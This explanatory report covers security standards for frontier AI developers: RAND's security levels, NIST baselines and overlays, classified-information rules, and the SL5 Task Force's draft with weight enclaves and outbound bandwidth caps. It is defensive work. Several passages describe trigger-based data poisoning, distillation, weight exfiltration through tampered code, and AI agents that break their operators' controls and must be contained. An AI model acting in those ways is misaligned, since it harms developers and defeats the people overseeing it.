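# Security standards for frontier AI development: fitting them to each use, revising them, and their cost to researchers

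## What AI developers protect, from whom, and what a security standard contains

A security standard is a written set of requirements that an organization follows to keep its systems and information safe. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have mostly had to use standards that governments and industry bodies wrote for other work. Since 2024, researchers have been writing security guidance specifically for AI development. This guidance has to protect against thieves and saboteurs, some of whom work for foreign intelligence services, while still allowing a company's own researchers to do their jobs.

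### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. An intruder who can change the weights as well as read them could plant behaviour that the developer never intended and pass it on to every user.

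Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give an attacker one working model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the attacker trains afterwards, provided the attacker has the chips, data and engineers to use it. An attacker without these could still sell the method to someone who has them. Participants in the paper's expert workshop thought that some of the most valuable insights were small enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

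Research infrastructure means the computers, networks, code stores and tools that researchers use to train and study models. An intruder there could reach the weights and the insights, and could also tamper with training code or test results so that the developer draws false conclusions about its own model. Internal AI tools can also expose sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show restricted material to staff who aren't allowed to see it.

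Training data is less attractive to thieves, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers, and a thief can do the same. Sabotage is a greater worry than theft. An attacker might poison the data by inserting doctored examples, so that a model trained on it leaks secrets when its input contains a particular trigger.

Model outputs are whatever a model produces, including its answers in tests. An outsider with enough of them can train an imitation (distillation) or try to reconstruct the model itself (model extraction) without breaking into a server. Outputs and response times can also reveal parts of a model's design. If staff run code that a model has written, a corrupted output can compromise the company's own systems.

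RAND concentrated on the theft of weights for two reasons. Weights combine all the costly ingredients of a model in one file, and that file is comparatively easy to guard because it runs to terabytes and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. An architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it. RAND set aside sabotage, the misuse of legitimate access to a model, and the theft of everything except weights.

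### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND's 2024 work. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories, which range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-in. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public.

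*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on their people, time and money, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Attacker class | Comparable effort | Typical cases | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
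| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: likely to stop most such efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to stop them |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Standard operations of many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to stop most of them |
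| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them |

The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, differ in frequency as well as size. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations.

The experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a given vector went into the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company could reasonably ignore them if it plans only for criminals and insiders, but not if it expects a foreign intelligence service.

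Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off personal devices. SL3 lets authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and adds a programme against insider threats. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which protects data from the host computer's operator while the computer processes it. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where a model is in production use. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

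The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals at the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores were a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, and they described feasibility at the time, which RAND expected to change for some vectors. RAND also stated that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are best used as a common scale for comparison, as later work has done. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, kept the same five attacker classes in their parallel scale for algorithmic insights.

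### From a catalogue to a rule

A level describes an outcome, and a company needs specific requirements to reach it. Companies usually find these in SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security and privacy requirements, called controls, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes.

One example of a control is AC-3(2), dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve an action before it happens, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough. Its one-line text, as reproduced in SPARTA's *AC-3(2)*, an entry in a catalogue of spacecraft defences, requires organizations to enforce dual authorization for "organization-defined privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions". These commands and actions are a parameter, which each organization using the control fills in for itself. The SPARTA entry ties the control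 to systems that can send commands to a spacecraft, but an AI developer would choose different commands and actions.

Most organizations start from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems of a given sensitivity, rather than picking controls one at a time. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organization rates the harm that would follow if a system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. A system that holds frontier model weights would presumably rate high.

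Yet none of the three baselines includes dual authorization, so a developer could implement the whole high baseline and still let one engineer copy the weights without a second person's approval. NIST did not design the baselines for organizations that face insider threats or "advanced persistent threats", the usual term for patient, well-resourced intruders such as state hacking groups. Those are the attackers in RAND's upper classes.

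Tailoring closes that gap by adding, removing or adjusting controls to suit a particular use. Two hypothetical cases in the same company show how much depends on what fills the blank.

Example – A researcher reads evaluation results

A researcher opens 40 files of test results in a day to see how a new model behaves. If a colleague had to approve each one, at two minutes per approval, this would take 80 minutes of the colleague's day, and the colleague would soon be approving without looking. Reading a result does not expose the model's weights. The company could instead require approval for sending evaluation results outside the company or deleting them. For ordinary reading, it could rely on individual logins, access limited to the project team, and a log that someone reviews.

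Example – An engineer copies the weights

Engineers seldom need to move a model's weights to a new cluster of computers, and a mistake or a theft would be irreversible. For this case, the company could fill the blank with "any command by which a person copies, exports or decrypts the weights". It could also require the second approver to come from another team, and split the decryption key so that neither person can act alone. The words "by which a person" exempt training software, which saves copies of the weights automatically, and the machines that answer users' questions, which load them automatically. If the blank read "any copying of the weights", both would stop until two people approved.

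The same control imposes a very different burden in each case. However, the company cannot tailor controls at will. NIST expects an organization to account for every control in its chosen baseline, record why it dropped any, and have a responsible official approve the decision. Where a control is unworkable but the risk remains, the organization should choose a compensating control that gives comparable protection, such as the reviewed log in the first example.

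If several developers agreed on how to fill such blanks, they could publish the result as an overlay, a set of tailoring decisions for one kind of system or use. An overlay can add, change or remove controls and set parameter values. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* lets any community with a shared interest write one. An overlay should also state how long it will remain in effect and which events would trigger an update.

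### Specific, light and updatable

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, is developing a standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's roughly 50 participants include AI company decision-makers, national security officials, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The group wants US laboratories to be able to switch on SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding to. It published a first draft of the standard in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53. The group thinks standards for frontier AI development should be specific to each use, do little harm to productivity, and be updatable.

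A security standard is specific to a use if it sets different rules for reading test results and for copying weights, even in the same building. It is easy on productivity if the people writing each rule count the hours it takes from researchers and choose the least obstructive measure that still stops the attack. It is updatable if somebody can change one rule without rewriting the whole standard when attackers learn a new technique or developers change how they train models.

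These aims conflict. If the blank in AC-3(2) names the exact copy command of one storage system, an auditor can check the logs in an afternoon, but the rule becomes obsolete when the company changes its storage. If the blank instead covers "sensitive operations on models", the wording will last for years, but two companies can both claim to meet it while doing quite different things. RAND described the same tension in existing frameworks. General ones, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved towards letting each organization set its own requirements, so organizations can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security. Prescriptive ones are clearer, but can lead an organization to focus on the list instead of its actual weaknesses. RAND leaned towards prescription because a failure at an AI company could harm many people outside it.

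Productivity conflicts with the other two aims as well. Every exception that spares researchers a delay adds a rule to learn and a path to guard, and attackers need only one path. Frequent updates also slow work, because staff must relearn procedures and engineers must rebuild tools. NIST deliberately slows changes to its baselines by putting them through public review, which keeps the baselines stable. Parameters partly solve this problem. A standard can keep its dual authorization requirement fixed for a decade while its owners revise the list of actions that require it every few months. This works for lists and numbers, but hardly at all for physical features such as walls and wiring.

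Someone also has to check compliance, which is harder when the rules are vague. A separate RAND report on AI security outlines several options: a government regulator for high-risk developers, a government programme that authorizes developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, or self-regulation with closer government help.

### Evidence on whether standards work

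A security standard works if it keeps attackers out without placing an unbearable burden on researchers, and no single kind of evidence covers both requirements. Readers can learn from a standard's text what a company would have to do and whether two of its rules conflict, but not whether anyone complies. The history of older government rules shows how often their owners revised them and what went wrong when they revised them late. For some technical controls, engineers can run the same job with and without the protection and compare the times. This comparison provides the strongest evidence of the burden on researchers, but it applies only to the equipment tested and leaves out the hours people spend waiting for approval.

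Histories of secrecy in other sciences are more likely to show slower damage, such as ideas that never spread because colleagues could not talk, though those sciences may have different working habits from AI laboratories. AI companies describe their own security from the inside, but they have an interest in looking secure. Experts can draw on attacks that the public never hears about. In RAND's interviews, however, they disagreed most about the strongest attackers and the most burdensome measures, the subjects on which developers most need an answer.

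Publicly known thefts and break-ins are the most direct evidence of how attackers get in, but they are a skewed sample. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted reported that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a tally of public cases will understate what the most capable attackers can do.

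## How government rules for classified and sensitive information differ by use

US government security rules take most of their computer controls from one catalogue, SP 800-53, but require different controls for different systems. The required controls depend on how much harm a breach would do, whether the information is classified, and whether an agency or a contractor runs the computers. They depend much less on what people do with the information.

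None of these rules automatically covers a frontier model. Outside nuclear weapons work, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified, is similarly tied to government work. A model that a company trains with its own money is a trade secret, and the rules bind the company only when it takes on government work. Even then, they mainly cover the government's information. A company can still adopt the rules voluntarily.

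### Federal systems and commercial clouds

Federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them must use NIST's low, moderate and high baselines. NIST designed the baselines for a typical office system that is networked, general-purpose and shared by several people, and whose owner has the staff and money to implement the controls. A training cluster fits most of this description, though it is hardly general-purpose.

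Because the highest of the three harm ratings determines the baseline, a system may have to meet controls that have little to do with its main risk. Suppose a company must keep the weights on a research cluster secret but could manage if the cluster went offline for a day. The cluster would rate high for secrecy and perhaps moderate for availability, so the whole high baseline would apply, including a requirement to keep a backup site ready to take over. NIST chose this method because a breach of one kind usually leads to others. However, NIST lets an organization remove or weaken controls that serve only one of the three aims if a risk assessment supports the change. The company could then drop the backup site requirement and keep every control that guards against theft.

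The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) uses the same approach for commercial cloud services that agencies buy. Its baselines start from NIST's, add controls and fill in many of the parameters. The high baseline has 410 controls, compared with 370 in NIST's. An independent assessor tests the service, an agency official authorizes it, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. An AI company that sells a chatbot to agencies would go through this process for the servers that run the chatbot, but the authorization might not cover the cluster where its researchers train the next model.

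### National security systems

Systems that handle classified information, or that support intelligence or military operations, follow a separate instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. The instruction, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022), starts from NIST's baselines but differs in three ways that matter to an AI laboratory.

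- The three ratings stay separate. A system might rate moderate for secrecy, moderate for integrity and high for availability, and its owner selects controls for each rating. This reduces the later work of removing controls that don't fit.
- CNSS assumes that insider threats exist, and that advanced persistent threats are targeting the systems and may already be inside them. NIST's baselines leave out both assumptions.
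- An organization cannot drop a control because it lacks the resources to implement it. NIST lists cost among the usual reasons for choosing a compensating control. CNSS also allows compensating controls, but if the organization finds none, it must record the gap and the associated risk for the official who authorizes the system.

Under the last of these, a laboratory with too few reviewers to check its researchers' code could not simply remove the review requirement, nor could it lower the system's rating to get a lighter set of controls.

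CNSS says its baselines give minimal protection against insiders and advanced persistent threats, and it expects organizations that need more to add overlays, such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018). The baselines also do not cover needs specific to classified information, which has its own overlay, or to links between networks at different classification levels.

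Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle Secret information, combines several of these documents. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a website for comparing the controls in IL6 and SL5, lists four layers:

1. FedRAMP High, the baseline for the most sensitive unclassified federal cloud systems
2. CNSSI 1253
3. the overlay for classified information
4. FedRAMP+, the Defense Department's own additions for cloud providers.

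Where two layers conflict, the later one applies. For example, if FedRAMP High required a yearly review and CNSSI 1253 a quarterly one, the provider would review quarterly unless the classified overlay or FedRAMP+ set another interval. An IL6 provider also needs separate infrastructure, a connection to the Defense Department's Secret network instead of the internet, and staff who are US citizens with security clearances.

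The SL5 Task Force uses IL6 as its starting point. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe only the differences from existing baselines. They plan to publish a detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 later, and expect SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines as well as the new ones.

### Contractors' own systems

A company that receives CUI under a defence contract normally has to meet SP 800-171. NIST derived this standard mainly from the moderate baseline, keeping the controls that protect secrecy and leaving out those that only concern availability or that only an agency could carry out. The Defense Department checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels:

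- Level 1 covers basic contract information that is less sensitive than CUI. The company checks itself against 15 requirements every year.
- Level 2 covers CUI and uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171's second revision. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for CUI that advanced persistent threats are likely to target, and Defense Department staff carry out the assessment.

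The department took the 24 extra requirements from SP 800-172, a NIST supplement written to address advanced persistent threats. The supplement also includes a dual authorization requirement, but the department did not select it for Level 3. A contractor could therefore hold the top certification and still let one administrator, acting alone, export its most sensitive files.

The National Industrial Security Program covers contractors that handle classified information. A company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it, so it cannot join just because it wants better security. The government also examines whether foreign owners could influence the company. To see classified information, employees must have a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need that particular information for their work. Non-citizens cannot hold an ordinary clearance, although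 the government occasionally grants them limited access. The citizenship rule would be a serious obstacle for a laboratory that recruits researchers internationally.

Contractors' classified computer systems mostly follow the same rules as agencies' own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) authorizes most contractors' classified systems. Its process manual (DCSA, 2020) draws on SP 800-53 and CNSSI 1253, and adds the programme's minimum requirements for insider threats.

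### Rooms and buildings

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings where people handle the most closely held US intelligence information. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the directive and its technical standards cover perimeter construction, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing, and TEMPEST countermeasures, which stop equipment from leaking information through stray electrical or radio signals. An accrediting official from an intelligence agency approves each facility before it opens.

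ICD 705 covers the physical space of a SCIF but not the computers inside, which fall under other rules. A laboratory could therefore build a fully compliant SCIF and still run badly secured software in it. The SL5 draft adapts a subset of the directive for a private company.

### The rules compared

The table describes the usual case, but individual contracts and agencies often add requirements. An authorizing official is a senior official who accepts the remaining risk of running a system.

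| Rules | What they protect | Who approves the system | Who may have access | Internet connection | Code that nobody has reviewed | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 baselines | Federal information, according to the harm from a breach | Agency's authorizing official | Screened users, limited to what their work requires from the moderate baseline up | Allowed, with controls at the boundary | From the moderate baseline up, only software on an approved list may run | Tailoring, with recorded reasons and official approval |
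| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems, with separate ratings for secrecy, integrity and availability | Authorizing official | As above; clearances for classified systems | Depends on the system and its overlays | Approved list, as above | Only on grounds of risk; lack of resources does not count |
| FedRAMP | Federal information in commercial clouds | Agency's authorizing official, after an independent assessment | Staff whom the provider has screened, and agency users | Allowed | Approved list from the moderate baseline up | Agency accepts a documented risk, usually with a date for fixing it |
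| IL6 | Defense information up to Secret in commercial clouds | Defense Information Systems Agency, then the official responsible for the system that uses the cloud | Cleared US citizens on the provider's staff, and cleared users | Not allowed | Approved list | Defense officials accept a documented risk |
| SP 800-171 and CMMC | CUI on contractors' systems | The company, an accredited assessor or the Defense Department, depending on the level | Authorized users, with no clearance needed | Allowed, if the company blocks all traffic that it has not approved | Either an approved list or a banned list | At Levels 2 and 3, 180 days to fix a limited set of gaps |
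| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | DCSA, for most contractors | Cleared people who need the information | Not allowed on classified systems | Controls based on CNSSI 1253 | DCSA approves tailoring for each system |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for compartmented intelligence | Accrediting official from an intelligence agency | People cleared for that information, and escorted visitors | Left to other rules | Left to other rules | Head of the intelligence agency grants a waiver |

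The rules differ most in their requirements for people and network connections. Their requirements for code are similar because most of them are based on the same NIST control, which is also the hardest one to fit to research.

### One research task under these rules

Example – A researcher fine-tunes a new model

A researcher at an AI laboratory wants to fine-tune an unreleased model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In the morning, the researcher writes 300 lines of code and downloads an open-source library for it. The code reads the model's weights and saves a new copy of them every hour. The first run crashes after a few minutes. By evening, the researcher has edited the code and restarted it ten times.

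Many of the ordinary controls carry over easily. At the moderate baseline and above, NIST requires organizations to give each user only the access their work requires, separate conflicting duties, control how information flows between systems, and log the use of special privileges. The laboratory could give this researcher's jobs access to only one model and send the logs to a security team that does not include the researcher. Most of the effort goes into setup, after which the controls would add little time to each run.

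The approved-software rule, CM-7(5), is much harder to apply. It lets only software on an approved list run, so its effect depends on what the laboratory puts on the list. Researchers typically write training code in Python, which a program called an interpreter runs. If the list names the interpreter, any Python script will run, including a malicious one, so the laboratory would satisfy the rule but get very little protection from it. If the list instead identifies each script by a digital fingerprint, every edit changes the fingerprint, and someone has to approve the script again. At half an hour per review, ten edits in a day would take five hours of a reviewer's time, and the researcher would spend most of the day waiting.

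Some controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue suit this work better. CM-7(6) confines user-installed software to an environment with limited privileges, and CM-7(7) does the same for certain kinds of program code. A laboratory could use them to let researchers run unreviewed code on a small practice model with no path to the real weights, and require review only before the code is used on an unreleased model. NIST put neither control in any baseline, so a laboratory that worked from the baselines alone could miss them. The high baseline does require a separate environment for testing changes before they are deployed, which would help if the laboratory treated training code as a change to the system.

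Thiergart and colleagues make a similar distinction. Under their draft, people must test and sign all code before it runs on systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights, while AI models conduct experiments in confined environments elsewhere.

On an IL6 or contractor-run classified system, the task would stall earlier because the system has no internet connection. The researcher could not download the library, so someone would have to check it and carry it across by an approved route. Colleagues without clearances could not help with the crash. If the laboratory also followed ICD 705, which would not affect the code, the researcher would have to work inside the facility and leave phones outside.

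These restrictions were written to protect other secrets, but they also stop some attacks on model weights. A remote attacker cannot copy weights over the internet from a network that is not connected to it. Attackers could still reach the weights through insiders, suppliers, removable media or physical access to the building.

### Threats to weights that the rules leave out

Fine-tuning software has to read the whole model and write new copies of it, so a thief who can alter that software does not need to get around the access rules. A malicious line of code in a downloaded library could send the weights anywhere the job is allowed to write, and the logs would record only permitted actions by an authorized job. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a related problem in AI chips, where an attacker could get data out by combining operations that are each permitted on their own.

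They also list data poisoning and distillation, which is training one model to imitate another using its answers. Rules about who may open a file do little against either attack, because poisoned data can come from an approved source and a paying customer is allowed to see the model's answers.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), NIST's catalogue of controls, names foreign intelligence entities among the threats its controls address. One control, SC-7(10), is specifically for preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. The catalogue gives an AI developer plenty to work with, but the baselines leave the developer to choose many of the relevant controls.

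The older rules generally don't address a model that breaks the rules on its own initiative, because they treat software as something that people run or tamper with. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued separate guidance on this problem. It uses the term "super intelligence", which an executive order in September made the US government's official name for AI (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

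NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which AI agents, systems that can act on their own, take a significant action that compromises their operator's controls without being told to by the operator or an attacker. It sets out ten practices, including designing technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, notifying the government, and verifying and strengthening containment before restarting the agents.

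The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary and aimed mainly at organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. The agencies tied the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes security outcomes in general terms, so a laboratory that works from SP 800-53 would have to translate the practices into specific controls.

### The NIST AI overlays

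NIST is also tailoring SP 800-53 to AI directly. NIST (2025) published a concept paper in August 2025 that proposed a series of overlays, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The series has five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

- Generative AI: an organization adapts or uses a model that produces text, images or other content.
- Predictive AI: an organization uses a model to forecast or classify, for example to screen job applications or decide on loans.
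- Single agents: an organization uses one AI agent that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision.
- Multiple agents: an organization uses several agents that work together.
- AI developers: an organization builds AI models.

For the last use case, which is the most relevant to frontier laboratories, NIST proposed linking SP 800-53 controls to two of its existing documents for developers. One covers secure software development for generative AI and identifies the parts of a model that most need protection. The other, still a draft, covers the misuse of powerful models.

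In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline with a plan for five reports. NISTIR 8605 would explain the method, 8605A would cover predictive AI, 8605B generative AI, 8605C developers, and 8605D both kinds of agent system. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It had originally planned to release the first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

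By early December 2026, the first draft had still not appeared on the project's page, which listed the concept paper and the January outline but no complete draft of any overlay. NIST had renamed the project on 20 October to follow the executive order, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* now calls it COSIS. The government's version of a frontier developer's use case is so far a paragraph describing its purpose.

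According to the outline, NIST staff plan to start from a NIST list of known attacks on AI systems and match each attack to SP 800-53 controls. They will then set aside the controls that an organization should already have and adapt the rest to the use case. The examples in the predictive AI overlay will be forecasting when machines need maintenance and screening job candidates.

For 10 of the outline's 11 sample controls, NIST proposed only additional explanation. For the other, vulnerability scanning, it also suggested a parameter value for when to scan: when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organization chooses.

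Some of the explanation would be useful to AI laboratories. NIST extended the rule on minimum access to AI agents and other automated users, and suggested giving each training pipeline its own identity and access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. In the fine-tuning example, these limits would stop a compromised job from reading other models' weights but would not protect the model it was training.

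The sample entry on preventing exfiltration fits a frontier developer less well. It applies the control when a model is in use or under maintenance but not during training, on the grounds that the impact may be lower then and ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent the loss. That might be reasonable for a company that forecasts equipment failures, but a frontier developer's nearly finished model on the training cluster may be its most valuable asset. NIST wrote this entry for users of predictive AI, so the developer overlay could well treat training differently.

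### How far a moderate baseline is from a state attacker

NIST wrote the outline assuming that a compromise of the AI system would cause moderate harm and that the organization had already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST defines moderate harm as a serious effect on the organization, its assets or individuals, and high harm as a severe or catastrophic one. If a frontier developer's warnings about misuse are right, the theft of its model by a foreign state would probably rate as high.

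The choice of baseline determines which safeguards NIST requires. The next table shows the lowest baseline that requires each of some safeguards that would matter against a capable thief.

| Safeguard | What it would do for model weights | First baseline that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-software list | Stop unknown programs from running near the weights | Moderate |
| Monitoring accounts for unusual use | Reveal an engineer's account copying files at an odd hour | High |
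| Penetration testing | Show whether skilled testers can break in | High |
| Separate test environment | Keep unfinished code away from live systems | High |
| Dual authorization | Stop one person from exporting the weights alone | None |
| Signed components | Block software that lacks a trusted digital signature | None |
| One-way data links | Let data into a protected network but not out | None |
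| Exercises that simulate a real attacker | Test whether staff notice and respond | None |

A laboratory that moved from the moderate baseline to the high one would gain several of these safeguards but still lack those in the last four rows. None of the three baselines even includes training staff to recognize advanced persistent threats.

RAND's security levels are based on the attacker, while NIST's impact ratings are based on the harm a breach would cause, so one can't be converted directly into the other. For example, a moderate-impact system might still attract a state's best hackers. But the moderate baseline appears to fall well short of SL4, RAND's level for standard state operations, and even further short of SL5. This comparison covers only the written requirements, and a laboratory that implemented the moderate baseline very well could be harder to steal from than one that implemented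 the high baseline badly.

NIST's assumption does not have to limit the final overlays. Six of the 11 sample controls, including the one on exfiltration, are already outside the moderate baseline. The outline's longer list of candidates, which NIST described as incomplete, includes penetration testing and splitting a system into separate parts, but not dual authorization or signed components. NIST also said it would revisit the moderate assumption and asked for alternatives. The developer overlay would be the obvious place to start from the high baseline, or to adopt CNSS's assumption that the intruder may already be inside.

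## The SL5 draft standard: networks, model weights and code

The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft standard for an AI laboratory that is close to fully automating its own research. In such a laboratory, models design and run many of the experiments, so stealing or sabotaging a model could do far more damage than it would today.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's top class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for one operation. A company might never notice such an attacker, so the draft standard includes physical limits that should protect the weights even when detection fails.

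The model itself is another possible attacker. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. Thiergart also said that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

The draft contains 43 controls in ten families. They cover only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and network layout, because the Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029.

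Other groups have also concluded that AI laboratories need a standard of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published a month before the draft, found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, and that laboratories either treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. It recommended overlays on SP 800-53, the approach the Task Force took. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, still found no established standards for the field. That month Thiergart presented the SL5 draft, which remains a voluntary proposal, at a workshop held by NIST (2026), in the same session as a RAND talk on a standard for SL3.

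### The isolated network

Under the draft, a company decides which of its models need SL5 protection. It develops, trains, keeps and runs these "covered models" on a private network with no outside connections.

The network can span several sites, which helps with recruitment. Thiergart pointed out that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. A company could put its chips where power is cheap and its researchers in a city office, as long as the office had the same physical protection as the data centre.

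The isolation is harder to reconcile with selling access to a model. RAND's version of SL5 made an exception for models in production use, while the draft has no exception for systems the public can reach. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a company at SL5 could run its models for users at all. The draft appears to let a company run them for its own research, but paying customers would presumably have to use a model that the company had not designated as covered.

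### Weight enclaves

Isolating the whole network would not be enough, because an attacker who got into any part of it, or a dishonest employee, could then look for the weights. The draft therefore puts the covered models in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks inside the larger one. An enclave also holds every system that has to read the weights directly:

- training and fine-tuning systems
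- the machines that run the finished model
- tools for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works by examining its internal calculations.

All other systems, including less risky models, stay outside the enclave. They can send questions to a covered model and receive its answers, but they cannot open the files that contain it.

Keeping the enclave small also reduces how much software the company has to trust. The think tank IFP reports that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines. No security team could check all of that against an OC5 attacker, but it might be able to check the much smaller part that needs access to the weights. Thiergart made a similar argument in 2025, calling for a "radically complexity-reduced" set of training software and describing the task of building one as an unsolved problem.

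Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves at different sites, but it may not connect them directly over a network. The Task Force has not decided whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack.

### The limit on outgoing data

Answers and results have to leave the enclave, and a thief could try to send the weights out by the same route. The draft's main defence is hardware at the enclave's boundary that limits outbound bandwidth, so that copying out a whole model would take too long to be useful. An undetected attacker who controlled the software inside the enclave would still have to get past this hardware.

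Companies set the cap themselves, based on the size of their models and the attackers they expect. The Task Force lists the right thresholds as an open question. Guo and Tomlinson also mention limiting the speed of gateways in high-security AI data centres but don't suggest a figure.

The method works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls. A cap also does little to protect algorithmic insights, which can be short enough to fit in an email. To catch smaller leaks, the draft relies on monitoring, including checks for data hidden in innocent-looking files.

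The cap applies to honest researchers too, and they may need more data than it allows. The draft suggests four ways to reduce the traffic. Each would make some research harder:

- Put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. Their traffic then never crosses the boundary, but their code has to meet the enclave's much stricter rules.
- Remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. A safety researcher who wants to know why the model gave an answer would have to analyse the reasoning inside the enclave.
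- Summarize results inside the enclave and send out only the summary. An average score takes up almost no space, but a researcher might miss the one strange answer that would have led to a discovery.
- Have the covered model send out a general plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out. This suits automated research, but the weaker models may misunderstand the plan or write worse code.

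These methods could save a lot of bandwidth, but someone has to decide in advance which information matters, which is easier for a routine test than for exploratory work.

### Connections between sites

All SL5 network traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryptors in sequence, each from a different supplier. If one has a flaw or a back door, the other should still protect the data. This comes from an NSA practice called the "Rule of Two". Each encryptor must also be validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption equipment, a stricter level than FedRAMP requires.

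Two devices in a row are less reliable than one, because the connection needs both to work. If an encryptor is built to block traffic when it fails, a single fault could cut off an office full of researchers from the data centre. The Task Force has not yet worked out how to provide backups for such encryptors.

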